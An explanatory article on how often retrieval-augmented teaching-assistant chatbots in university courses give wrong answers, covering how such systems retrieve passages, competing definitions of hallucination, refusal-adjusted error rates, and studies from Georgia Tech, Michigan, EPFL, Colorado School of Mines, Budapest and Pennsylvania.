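# Teaching-assistant chatbots in universities as a test of how often retrieval-augmented AI answers are wrong

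## How a course assistant answers a question, and what counts as a wrong answer

A course assistant is a chatbot that answers students' questions about one university course from that course's syllabus, slides, textbook, and lecture transcripts. Students ask it when an assignment is due, how the late policy works, or what a semantic network is. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages in the course documents that look relevant to the question, and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses them to write a reply. An answer produced this way is called grounded, whether or not it is right.

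Courses appeal to people who want to know how often grounded answers are wrong. One person can read all the documents (the AI Tutor at Deakin University in Australia worked from 38 files), and hundreds of students ask questions because they need the answers. The instructor knows the right answers and, for deadlines and rules, has the authority to set them. A running course also shows what students really ask, which a test set can't. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), the engineers who built the AI Tutor, overstate this point in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They conclude that "validation of a RAG system is only feasible during operation", because nobody knows beforehand what users will type. Instructors can still write test questions in advance, and several teams have done so.

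The oldest well-known course assistant is Jill Watson, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Goel's *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) describes how an online master's course there was drawing thousands of forum posts a term, so in 2016 the teaching group built a program on IBM's Watson platform. It matched new questions to a library of old ones and replied only when its confidence exceeded 97%. A 2019 version answered from the syllabus instead. The next version used ChatGPT, drew on textbooks, slides and video transcripts as well, and reached classes in fall 2023, according to Goel's *The Return of Jill Watson* (2024). Basu, Brown and colleagues count more than 17,000 questions from 1,102 students in 24 class sections since then. The *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from AI-ALOE, the US research institute behind the project, reports that by spring 2026 Jill Watson could mix diagrams with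 text, take spoken questions and run inside Canvas or Moodle. An instructor could set one up in under an hour, while the original took about 1,500 hours. Other universities have built their own assistants. The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026) reports that JeepyTA, at the University of Pennsylvania, started in fall 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, later moved to GPT-4o, and had served 14 courses by spring 2025.

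### One question, step by step

Suppose a student has been chatting with the assistant about Assignment 2 and types "When is it due?" In *Jill Watson*, Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) published the algorithm that handles such a question, with enough detail to see where it can fail. They tested it with a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each PDF into paragraphs and joins these into passages of at least 500 characters, or 90 to 100 words. Neighbouring passages overlap by half, so a cut is less likely to separate two sentences that belong together. ChatGPT then cleans up each passage, gives it a short heading and writes a summary. The summary is there because it tends to bring together details that a syllabus may put on separate lines, such as an exam's name and its date.

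Errors can start at this stage. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes sixteen kinds of error. One of its examples is a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the name was in a different passage, so the search ranked the useful passage too low to retrieve it. A course schedule could cause the same error if it puts "Assignment 2" at the bottom of one page and the date at the top of the next.

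A search for "When is it due?" would match every deadline in the course, so ChatGPT first uses the earlier conversation to rewrite the student's message as "When is Assignment 2 due?" The prompt includes three worked examples to guide the rewriting. If the student has moved on to Assignment 3, they will get the wrong date even if every later step works correctly.

ChatGPT next classifies the message as a greeting, a question about Jill Watson itself, a question for the course documents, or something irrelevant. Irrelevant messages get a fixed, polite request to rephrase. Taneja and colleagues concede that this filter can reject questions whose answers are in the documents.

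The deadline question goes on to the search. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the question (with the student's earlier questions placed in front of it) into a vector *q*. A companion encoder has already converted every passage into a vector *p* of the same length, and every summary too. Training has aligned the two encoders so that a question and a passage that answers it tend to point in the same direction. The program measures how nearly they do so by cosine similarity:

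$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but an invented example with two shows what can go wrong. In this example, a question about the Assignment 2 deadline has the vector (3, 4), the passage giving that deadline has (4, 3), and the passage giving the Assignment 3 deadline has (5, 12). The question's similarity to the Assignment 2 passage is 24/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the Assignment 3 passage is 63/65 ≈ 0.97, so the wrong passage ranks first. Deadline notices in one syllabus share almost all their words, which makes them hard to tell apart by overall similarity.

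Jill Watson scores each passage by its text or its summary, whichever is closer to the question, and keeps the best twenty. If a student asks for a date that appears only in the twenty-first passage, the model won't receive it. Barnett and colleagues list answers that rank too low to reach the model as one of their seven failure points.

The program sends ChatGPT the first five of the twenty passages, along with the conversation so far, the current date, and each passage's document name and page number. The prompt tells the model to use only these passages, to cite document and page, and to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. If the model doesn't answer, the program sends the next five passages, and repeats this until the model answers or the passages run out. One published reply gives the deadline for "Mini-Project 2" as Monday, September 25, 2023 at 9 am and cites page 13 of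 the syllabus.

The model can still give a wrong answer when the prompt contains a good passage. It may give the assignment's opening date instead of its closing date, or fill a gap from its general knowledge. In Jill Watson's first term on ChatGPT, a student asked for introductory material on the "RPM project", and the reply expanded RPM as "Resource Planning and Management". In that course, RPM stands for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test. Jill Watson corrected itself after the student objected, but a student who didn't know the term would have had no reason to object.

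A system can also give a wrong answer when the documents don't contain the right one. Leung and colleagues asked their own RAG system how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. Jill Watson's retry loop probably makes this mistake more likely, because when the course materials don't contain an answer, the system can try up to four batches of partly relevant text, and an unsupported answer from any one of them is enough to end the search.

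Before the student sees the answer, ChatGPT judges whether the five passages imply it, a relation logicians call entailment. If it judges that they don't, the student still gets the answer, but with a warning that confidence is low and advice to check it. The judgement can be mistaken in either direction, and how reliable such automatic checks are has to be tested by experiment. Even a flawless check would compare the answer only with the five passages, so it would pass an answer that repeated a false date from the syllabus. The version students used in fall 2023 had neither the citations nor the warning, so results from that term come from a simpler system than the published one.

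Leung and colleagues tested their system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic grader (a language model that compares each reply with a reference answer) marked 832 replies as wrong. A second program traced 239 of these to the way the documents were cut up, 262 to the search, 59 to a re-ranking step that Jill Watson lacks, and 272 to the writing of the answer. Only 34 of the wrong replies, or 4%, were classed as fabricated content, the error most people worry about with chatbots. That figure is rough, because the program agreed with human annotators about the responsible step in only 58% of the cases they checked. Still, better cutting and a wider search reduced the wrong replies from 832 to 534, which suggests that the early steps caused many of them. A stronger language model would help with the writing, but it could not supply a deadline that is missing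 from the retrieved passages.

### Supported, true, and an answer to the question

Leung and colleagues left faults in the documents themselves out of their catalogue. This omission matters in a course because instructors change things such as deadlines, which can leave the documents out of date. An expert reading a reply therefore has to check both whether the retrieved passages support it and whether it is true. A reply about a deadline can pass both checks, either one alone, or neither.

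| Retrieved passages | Real deadline | Reply | Supported by the passages? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllabus page: Assignment 2 due Friday | Friday | Friday | Yes | Yes |
| The same page, but the instructor has moved the deadline in a forum post that nobody added to the assistant's documents | Monday | Friday | Yes | No |
| A description of Assignment 2 without a date | Friday | Friday | No | Yes |
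| A description of Assignment 2 without a date | Friday | Thursday | No | No |

The out-of-date syllabus is an awkward case because the assistant has quoted it faithfully and cited it accurately, so a student who follows the citation finds the same wrong date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report a similar error from their tests of commercial legal research tools that use RAG. One reply relied on an abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court had since overturned, and cited a real and still valid case that described the overturned ruling. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the source, understand it and know its legal status to notice the error. According to the OECD chapter, syllabi often change within a semester, and JeepyTA can now take in instructors' later announcements. That helps if instructors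 post them where the assistant can read them.

When the model answers "Friday" without a source, perhaps because the other assignments are due on Fridays, its claim is unsupported even though it is true. The student isn't harmed this time, but answering without a source can produce the wrong day in another week.

A reply can also be supported and true but lack helpfulness, meaning that it doesn't give the student what they asked for. If a student asks when Assignment 2 is due, for example, the assistant might answer that students submit it as a PDF and that it counts for 15% of the grade. Leung and colleagues give a real example, in which their system was asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes and gave the verdict and the sentence.

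Whether an answer is correct depends partly on the course. The OECD chapter describes a course on educational data mining in which models must be tested on data from students they were not trained on. A general chatbot may suggest a simple random split of the data, which is wrong in this course although it would be acceptable elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues add that teachers often want a reply that teaches, so a correct answer alone can be the wrong kind of reply.

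For these reasons, it is most practical to count wrong answers, meaning those a course expert judges incorrect for the question asked, whatever the cause. The outdated Friday, the guessed Thursday and the reply with no date all count as wrong, but the Friday that was correct by luck does not.

### Why "hallucination rate" can mean several things

Many studies count hallucinations instead. The word usually means a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, but researchers have never agreed on one definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace its history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it covered anything the source did not support, even if it was true. It is now used more loosely for factual errors in general. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) still emphasises the source, so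 if the supplied text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer counts as a hallucination even though it is factually correct.

Two published definitions of hallucination classify the same replies about the deadline differently. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) defines a hallucination as text with no basis in the data that the model received, either in training or with the question. By this definition, the lucky guess of Friday is a hallucination, but the outdated Friday deadline isn't. Magesh and colleagues call a reply a hallucination if it contains false information or wrongly claims that a source supports it. By their definition, the outdated deadline is a hallucination, but the lucky guess is one only if the reply cites a page that doesn't contain the date. Without a citation, they would class it as incomplete. They also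 use "grounded" in a legal sense, for an answer that rests on law in force, while computer scientists mean only that the answer sticks to the documents supplied.

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference for what is true, a part of that reference which the model can see, and a rule for which source wins when two conflict. A reply contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference and rule. Claims whose truth the reference leaves open don't count. If a course treats the syllabus as final, "Friday" is fine. If the latest announcement overrides the syllabus, "Friday" is a hallucination, even though the model never saw the announcement. The scheme doesn't prescribe a rule, but it requires graders to write one down before they start, which is easy in a course because the instructor can decide. Otherwise, two teams could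 grade the same hundred replies and publish different hallucination rates without either making a mistake. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues that the choice of definition also shapes what is measured by benchmarks, the fixed question sets that researchers use to compare models.

### Refusals and the two error rates

A refusal is a reply in which the assistant says it cannot answer. Sometimes that is the best reply available. When a student asked Jill Watson for the grading rubric of a homework assignment, the rubric wasn't in the passages, so the assistant said so and pointed the student to Canvas or the instructor. At other times the answer is in the documents but the search missed it. Leung and colleagues count an unwarranted refusal as an error. Magesh and colleagues don't count refusals as hallucinations, and their refusal category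 also includes irrelevant answers, so the reply about PDFs and grade weights would probably belong there.

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a total, and refusals are why the choice of total matters. Let students ask *N* questions, and let the assistant refuse *R* of them and give *W* wrong answers, with refusals counted separately:

$$\text{error rate per question asked}=\frac{W}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{error rate per question answered}=\frac{W}{N-R}$$

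If students in a hypothetical course ask 100 questions, and the assistant refuses 20 and answers 8 of the other 80 wrongly, the error rate is 8/100 = 8% of questions asked, or 8/80 = 10% of questions answered. The first rate is the risk that a student about to ask a question will get a wrong answer, and the second is the risk that an answer the student has already received is wrong.

A gap of two percentage points is easy to ignore, but it widens as refusals rise. If a second assistant refuses 60 of the same 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, its error rate is 5% of questions asked, which is lower than the first assistant's, but 12.5% of questions answered, which is higher. If a report gives only one of these rates and no refusal count, readers can't work out the other.

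Jill Watson's early record shows how an assistant can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Goel's 2020 paper reports its "coverage", the share of questions it could answer, and its "precision", a measure of how many it answered correctly. Between spring 2017 and fall 2019, coverage rose from about 20% to over 96%, and precision rose from about 80% to over 86%. If precision there means correct answers as a share of questions answered, the error rate per question answered fell from about 20% to 14%, but wrong answers per hundred questions asked rose from about 4 to about 13 because the assistant was answering nearly every question.

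Goel also tracked which questions were "valid", meaning within the assistant's range, which gives a third possible total. In the first weeks of one course in fall 2019, the staff introduced the program as an AI teaching assistant. Students asked it 60 questions, of which 22 were valid. Others were about topics like the meaning of life. For the next few weeks, the staff presented it to the same students as a "syllabus agent", and 72 of 80 questions were valid. Goel attributes the change to the new name, which is plausible, though students may also ask more practical questions once a term is under way.

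## Expert grading of answers to fixed sets of student questions

The simplest way to estimate an error rate is to collect questions, give each one to the assistant, and ask people who know the course to grade the replies. In *Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning*, O'Dell and DeOrio (2025) did this with questions that students had asked in a web programming elective at the University of Michigan. The course enrols over 400 students each semester, according to their slides. Students build three versions of an Instagram clone, then a system that splits a computation across several machines, then a search engine.

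The course forum supplied 2,878 usable questions from three semesters. O'Dell and DeOrio held back 340 for the test and added the other 2,538, with their answers, to the assistants' document collection, which also included project specifications, tutorials, lectures and lab slides. One assistant could search the documents for the whole course, and five others could each search those for one project. All six retrieved up to four documents per question and passed them to GPT-4, a model from 2023. For comparison, ChatGPT Pro answered the same questions using GPT-4 without course materials.

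The course-wide assistant answered 80% of the questions correctly, the single-project assistants 77%, and ChatGPT 70%. Graders rated 70% of the replies from both kinds of course assistant as helpful, but only 26% of ChatGPT's.

The graders counted a reply as correct if it was right for the question considered alone, and as helpful if it would move the student forward on the project and a staff member might reasonably have given it. One student asked whether the timestamps on a page should update in real time or only when the page reloads. The course-wide assistant replied that they should update on reload, and named the software library to use. ChatGPT listed the considerations for each approach and left the choice to the student, who needed to know what the assignment required. The graders noticed that some of ChatGPT's replies were correct only because they were long enough to include the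 right answer among several others, so its 70% score overstates its accuracy.

O'Dell and DeOrio call every incorrect reply a hallucination, so the 20% hallucination rate they report for the course-wide assistant is an error rate per question asked. They instructed the assistants to say so when they couldn't answer, but don't report how often this happened, so the error rate per question answered is unknown.

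### Easy projects and clear questions

The overall figure hides large differences between projects.

| Project | Questions | Clear | On-topic | Correct, single-project assistant | Correct, course-wide assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Static website | 74 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2. Website with server code | 79 | 77% | 85% | 65% | 70% |
| 3. Website with browser code | 62 | 90% | 82% | 76% | 84% |
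| 4. Distributed computation | 60 | 88% | 95% | 82% | 85% |
| 5. Search engine | 65 | 88% | 92% | 65% | 65% |

The course-wide assistant's error rate depended on the mix of questions in the test. Without Project 1, it would have been about 25% instead of 20%. An instructor whose course material is closer to Project 5 should expect an error rate above 20%.

The graders also rated whether each question was clear, meaning an instructor could answer it without asking a follow-up question, and on-topic, meaning it had enough detail to show which project it was about. Of the questions, 84.4% were clear and 90.9% were on-topic. Both kinds got correct and helpful answers more often than the rest. The differences were statistically significant but small, and O’Dell and DeOrio conclude that screening for good questions isn't worth much effort.

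I would be wary of reading even a small causal effect into this.

In Project 1, the questions were always on-topic and the answers nearly always right, while Project 2 scored low on both, so part of the link between question quality and answer quality may reflect which projects were hard. The ratings are also debatable. In the published example of a high-quality question, a pair of students don't know why their file passes the tests on their own machine but fails the automatic grader. Most instructors would have to ask a follow-up question before answering. The low-quality example is a question about whether the program must throw an error if the templates directory doesn't exist, which anyone who knows the project could easily answer.

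### How firm the Michigan figures are

With 340 questions, chance in which questions ended up in the test set matters a little. The usual 95% margin of error for a share of 80% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{340}}\approx 0.043$$

or about 4 points either way, so the course-wide assistant's true rate of correct answers on questions like these is probably between 76% and 84%. For Project 5 alone, with 65 questions and 65% correct, the margin is about 12 points.

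This margin is valid only if the questions were drawn at random and graded without error. It also leaves out variation in the model, which can answer the same question differently on another day, as O'Dell and DeOrio acknowledge. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) accounted for this variation by running each model ten times on its 50 course questions and averaging the results, which is practical only if grading takes little effort.

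The grading at Michigan is a bigger worry. For each question, one instructor typed it into the three chatbots and graded the replies, so the grader knew which system had written each one. ChatGPT's long lists would probably have given it away in any case. Each reply also received only one grade, so we can't tell how often two instructors would have disagreed. Helpfulness grades are more vulnerable to both problems than correctness grades, since they depend on what the grader thinks a good teaching assistant would write. Still, the 10-point gap in correctness is easier to doubt than the 44-point gap in helpfulness, which would take an extraordinary bias to produce.

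The document collection may also have made the test easier, because the held-back questions came from the same three semesters as the forum threads that the assistants could search. If ten students hit the same bug in one week and one of their questions was in the test, the assistant could look up the instructor's answers to the other nine, including answers posted later. An assistant used in a course would not have such threads in the first week of a new project.

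O'Dell and DeOrio used a chi-square test, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than chance would usually produce. Correctness differed significantly across the three kinds of chatbot (p = 0.012), but not between the course-wide and single-project assistants (p = 0.512). The standard version of this test assumes independent groups, but all the systems answered the same 340 questions, and a question that is hard for one system is often hard for the others.

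The course-wide assistant got about 272 questions right and ChatGPT about 238, a difference of 34. If the assistant was right on 34 questions that ChatGPT got wrong, and the two did equally well on every other question, that would be very strong evidence for the assistant. If the assistant alone was right on 82 questions and ChatGPT alone was right on 48, the evidence would be much weaker. The chi-square test gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the totals. McNemar's test would distinguish them because it uses only the questions on which the two systems differ, but O'Dell and DeOrio publish only the totals.

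If the same questions tend to be hard for every system, the ordinary unpaired test understates the evidence for a difference between systems. The finding that course materials improved correctness therefore probably holds despite this objection. The finding of no difference between course-wide and single-project assistants is less secure, because a paired test might have detected a small gap.

### Jill Watson's 150 questions

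The Georgia Tech team tested Jill Watson on 150 questions that four students wrote from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of a course on AI. As instructed, the students included some questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, for which the right reply was "I don't know". Human graders compared each reply with a reference answer and marked it pass or fail. The graders agreed fairly well with one another.

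In their paper on Jill Watson, Taneja and colleagues report that the system gave passing answers to 76.7% of the questions. OpenAI's Assistants service, which also answers from uploaded files, did so for 31.3%, and the older Jill Watson, which didn't use a large language model, for 26.0%. The first two ran on the same late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the gap must come from the search, the prompts and the other steps around the model. Taneja and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service searched badly formatted PDF text and discouraged "I don't know" replies. Discouraging those replies would lower its score on a test with deliberately unanswerable questions.

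The figures usually quoted are slightly different. Goel cites the same paper but gives 78.7% for Jill Watson and 30.7% for OpenAI's service. On 150 questions, that is three more passes for Jill Watson and one fewer for OpenAI. The change is unexplained but doesn't affect the comparison.

The figures for harmful answers are easier to misread. Graders went back over the failed replies and marked some as harmful, meaning that they contained misleading or false information that could hurt a student. Goel's table lists 2.7% for Jill Watson and 14.4% for OpenAI's service. These have to be shares of the failed replies. The same table puts "confusing" replies at 54.0% for Jill Watson, which is impossible as a share of all replies when only 21.3% failed. Multiplying each harmful share by the failure rate gives the risk per question:

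$$0.027\times 0.213\approx 0.6\%\qquad\qquad 0.144\times 0.693\approx 10\%$$

| Account | System | Correct | Harmful, as a share of failures | Harmful, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues | Jill Watson | 76.7% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Taneja and colleagues | OpenAI Assistants | 31.3% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| Goel | Jill Watson | 78.7% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Goel | OpenAI Assistants | 30.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% |

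The paper's percentages correspond to 2 harmful replies out of 150 for Jill Watson and 17 for OpenAI's service. Goel's percentages are not quite consistent, because his failure shares for Jill Watson fit 37 failed replies almost exactly, but a pass rate of 78.7% leaves only 32. Either way, the harmful rate for Jill Watson is based on one or two replies. Two in 150 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, so "0.6%" is far less precise than it sounds.

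A September 2025 news item from Georgia Tech correctly describes 2.7% as the share of Jill Watson's errors that were harmful, but it then says that harmful failures by OpenAI's service occurred "14.4% of the time", when that figure is also a share of errors. Its headline says that Jill Watson outperforms ChatGPT "in Real Classrooms", although the accuracy figures come from questions prepared before any students used the assistant. Georgia Tech compared students with and without Jill Watson in a separate experiment.

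Goel also reports results from several other prepared question sets, for the AI course, an introductory programming course and an English course at a technical college. Accuracy ranged from about 75% to about 97%, depending mainly on the source of the answer. Jill Watson answered about 75–80% of questions correctly when the answer was in a syllabus and usually more than 90% when it was in a textbook. Textbook concepts such as semantic networks appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model can often explain them correctly even if the search goes wrong. The training data does not include this term's due dates, so the model has to get them from the search.

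### More recent tests

A test at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found the same weakness. In *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for a data science course that takes questions in Mandarin and replies in both Mandarin and English. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the assistant ran on GPT-4. The researchers tested it on 91 forum posts translated into Mandarin, made up of the most viewed posts and a random selection of the others. Two of the researchers graded each reply, and the course instructor settled disagreements.

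Replies about course logistics were correct 81% of the time, compared with 98% for programming and 100% for both concepts and software setup. That works out to 5 wrong answers in 91, 4 of them about logistics. Typically, a student had asked about a specific requirement, such as how to format a plot, the retrieved passages didn't cover it, and the reply relied on an assumption without stating that the information was missing. With only 21 logistics posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. The pattern is more believable because Jill Watson's syllabus results agree with it.

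The two teams graded differently, so the error rate of about 5% can't be compared directly with Michigan's 20%. Shen and colleagues called a reply correct if it contained no misinformation, even if it didn't deal with the student's problem. They scored that separately as helpfulness, and 16% of all replies and 38% of those about logistics failed. Some of these would count as wrong under a definition that requires a reply to be right for the question.

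Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, tested a newer but much smaller model at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. They further trained a compact version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on past exchanges between students and staff in a calculus course. Every question on the course website is attached to a paragraph or exercise, so the model received the right passage without searching for it. Errors in this test therefore come almost entirely from how the model wrote its answers.

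Five calculus instructors graded replies to 150 questions that the course instructor had picked as representative. They rated 75.3% fully correct, 12% mostly correct with minor issues, and 12.7% incorrect. The error rate is therefore about 13%, or 25% if replies with minor issues count as errors. The instructors said that the mistakes were usually subtle, and so hard for a student working alone to spot. Like the graders at Michigan, they knew which answer came from the model, because the survey form showed it beside the instructor's.

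Two other results from 2026 are harder to interpret. *Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations* (Han and Emara, 2026) reports that an assistant for a first programming course in Toronto gave accurate answers 93% of the time and complete ones 83% of the time. Its references to the textbook were correct 89% of the time. A single teaching assistant graded the answers, and the paper doesn't state which model was used or how many questions were graded. *EduGuard* (2026) reports 86.7% correct answers and 6.8% hallucinations on public forum posts from CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course. Many of those posts referred to code or course files that the system couldn't see, which probably lowered its score.

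The studies that name the answering model used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or a small open model. These are older models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors on the calculus and programming questions. They may improve less on logistics questions, where the search often fails to retrieve the fact the student needs. A better model could respond more often that it lacks the information, but none of these tests measured whether it would.

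### What a fixed set can and can't measure

Fixed question sets are most useful for comparing systems. If two assistants answer the same questions, neither can look better because its students asked easier ones. The same questions can also be used to test later models. Barghorn and colleagues used 40 questions this way to choose among several models before they built anything. Grading took the instructor about three and a half hours per model, or roughly five minutes per reply. At that pace, grading the 1,020 replies in the Michigan study once would take about 90 hours, which helps explain why no reply was graded twice.

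Test designers can save time by having a language model write the questions. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), GPT-5.5 generated 100 questions about the syllabi of 97 courses. Some reused the wording of a passage, some paraphrased it, some needed several passages, and some had no answer in the documents, to test whether the system would refuse. This mix covers the kinds of failure the designers thought of. But students may ask incomplete or confused questions, which a model usually doesn't produce when it works from a passage, and the designers may not know in advance whether the documents can answer them.

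Real forum posts are better in this respect, but some contain images, which a text-only system can't process. Shen and colleagues discarded 238 of their 620 posts for this reason. O'Dell and DeOrio kept such posts but removed the images, so their assistants had to answer some questions with less information than the staff had. Students also wrote these posts for human staff, and may write differently to a chatbot.

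Asking students to rephrase test questions doesn't reliably solve this. Verşebeniuc, Elands and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried it at Maastricht University in June 2024 with a GPT-3.5 assistant that answered questions about project rules. They gave 64 students eight invented scenarios, such as a student missing an exam because the bus left early, and asked them to work out the consequences, using the assistant for half of them. The students were told to put their questions in their own words, but enough of them ignored this that the researchers disabled copying and pasting.

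Most fixed tests also stop after one reply. In a conversation, a student can rephrase a question after a poor answer or object to a wrong one, as the student who knew what RPM stood for did. Students also send messages like "When is it due?", which depend on earlier messages and so don't appear in a set of self-contained questions. The error rate for single replies could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for whole conversations.

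When EPFL's assistant answered students on the course forum in fall 2025, the instructor reviewed every reply and deleted 44.7% of them, although the panel had found only 12.7% incorrect in the fixed test. The instructor explained that most were deleted because they were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student meant, not because of factual errors. There were signs of this in the fixed test, where the panel judged that fewer than half of the replies fully gave students the kind of help they wanted, such as a hint or a check of their work. Students on the forum also sent photos of their handwritten notes, so the team had to add a program that converts images to text.

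## Audits of answers given in live courses

In a log audit, an expert grades a sample of the answers that an assistant gave students during a course. The students' questions still have the typos, pasted code and missing context that tend to be cleaned up in prepared question sets. Such audits are rare. Many teams log hundreds or thousands of questions, sort them by topic and survey the students, but do not grade the answers.

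### Thirteen errors in 600

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, audited a GPT-4 course assistant. By spring 2024, the assistant had reached about 2,000 students in six courses at the Colorado School of Mines, Cornell University and the University of Colorado Denver.

The audit covered only three computer science courses at Mines in one semester: an introductory course open to every student, a course on computer organisation, and an advanced course on operating systems. In total, 589 users started 12,060 conversations. The team drew 200 conversations at random from each course and judged 554 of the 600 replies (92.33%) correct and helpful, 33 (5.5%) unhelpful, and 13 (2.17%) erroneous.

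Nearly half of the 13 errors were slips in calculation, and the rest were misunderstandings of a concept. One reply went wrong in its last step and gave about 1.47 × 10⁻³⁸ instead of 7.96 × 10⁻³⁹. Another gave the wrong average time for a processor to fetch data when some of it is in a cache, a small and fast memory, because the assistant misread the formula. When the data isn't in the cache, the formula has to count both the time spent looking there and the time spent getting it from main memory. A better search of the course documents probably would not have prevented either mistake, but a stronger model might have.

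With 13 errors in 600 replies, the true error rate is between about 1.3% and 3.7%, allowing for chance. The definition of an error makes a larger difference. The 33 unhelpful replies were not closely relevant to the question or didn't help with it, and a course expert would call at least some of them wrong. The rate of wrong answers is between 2.2% and 7.7%, depending on how many of these are counted. Refusals were not counted separately, so the error rate per question answered is unknown.

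The assistant's design probably also kept the figure down. More than half of the conversations took place in a homework mode, which gives hints instead of answers. A hint to look again at where a loop ends contains much less that could be wrong than a finished solution does.

Liu and colleagues don't say who graded the replies, how many people looked at each one, or how often the graders agreed. They declare that they are current or former employees of HiTA AI, the company behind the assistant. The title page lists Hoang, Stolman, Kizilcec and Wu under HiTA AI, and also gives university posts for Kizilcec and Wu. This doesn't show that the count is wrong, but deciding whether a reply is helpful takes judgement, and outside graders would have been more convincing.

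### An entrance exam in Budapest

Németh, Tátrai and colleagues (2024), in *Using a RAG-enhanced large language model in a virtual teaching assistant role*, graded fewer answers but published a more detailed breakdown. Their assistant also used GPT-4 and searched two statistics textbooks. Over two months, 19 people preparing for the entrance exam to a master's programme at Eötvös Loránd University asked it 825 questions. An instructor with seven years of teaching experience assessed a random sample of the answers.

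| Instructor's judgement | Answers | Share of 213 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and relevant | 149 | 70.0% |
| Correct, with added claims not found in the textbooks | 23 | 10.8% |
| Mostly correct, some details missing | 10 | 4.7% |
| Minor inaccuracies | 19 | 8.9% |
| Clearly misleading or incorrect | 10 | 4.7% |
| Repeated the question without helping | 2 | 0.9% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because the published percentages are inconsistent. The abstract gives 6% of answers as misleading and 76% as fully correct, while the results section gives 5% and 79%.

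Counted strictly, the error rate is 4.7%. It rises to 14.6% if the two useless repetitions and the 19 minor inaccuracies are included. Neither figure includes the 23 answers, about one in nine, that the instructor accepted as valid but that made claims unsupported by the books the assistant was supposed to rely on. An audit that checked only for false statements would have missed them.

Before grading, the team also removed eight questions that the system had failed to answer and five about concepts that don't exist or contradict themselves. Questions like those five belong in an audit, because a student who half remembers a lecture can easily ask about a statistical test that doesn't exist, and an assistant that treats the test as real gives the kind of answer that people worry about. If the assistant had treated all five concepts as real, the strict error rate would have been 6.9%. The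 team also removed non-academic questions. These probably included students' questions about the exam procedure, on which the assistant had no information. Fixed tests suggest that course assistants do worst on practical questions of this kind.

*Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) describes five homework tutors in an introductory course with 455 students, about half of whom tried them. The tutors replied accurately to 98% of the questions within their intended scope. Excluding other questions may not change the figure much, since the vast majority of interactions were legitimate homework questions, but a student with a question outside the scope can't rely on the 98% figure.

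All these rates are well below the 20% that GPT-4 got wrong in the fixed test at Michigan, but this doesn't show that assistants do better in live courses. The Michigan questions also came from real students, many of them stuck on large programming projects, and the graders had no middle category for replies with minor faults. The Budapest assistant worked from textbooks on a standard subject, and Jill Watson also scored above 90% on that sort of material.

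### Comparing the assistant with human teaching assistants

Whether a 5% error rate is good depends on how often human teaching assistants are wrong. In *Large Language Models for Education*, Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025) set out to compare a chatbot with human assistants at the University of Pennsylvania. They ran the chatbot, ChemTAsk, for nine weeks in a graduate course on biological chemistry in spring 2024. Students emailed a question, a program found the best-matching paper or lecture transcript, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, which arrived after two minutes on average. The log contains 233 exchanges.

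After the course, the researchers picked 50 of the students' questions, spread across the nine weeks. Five experienced teaching assistants answered ten each, with 30 minutes per question. The researchers recruited 14 people who had passed a graduate course in the field to grade the human and machine answers without being told which was which. Three of them graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales.

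ChemTAsk scored higher for understanding what the student wanted (4.5 against 4.2) and for correctness (4.7 against 4.5). Both differences were statistically significant. It had no significant advantage on the other three scales, which covered the source provided, the relevance of the information and the amount of detail.

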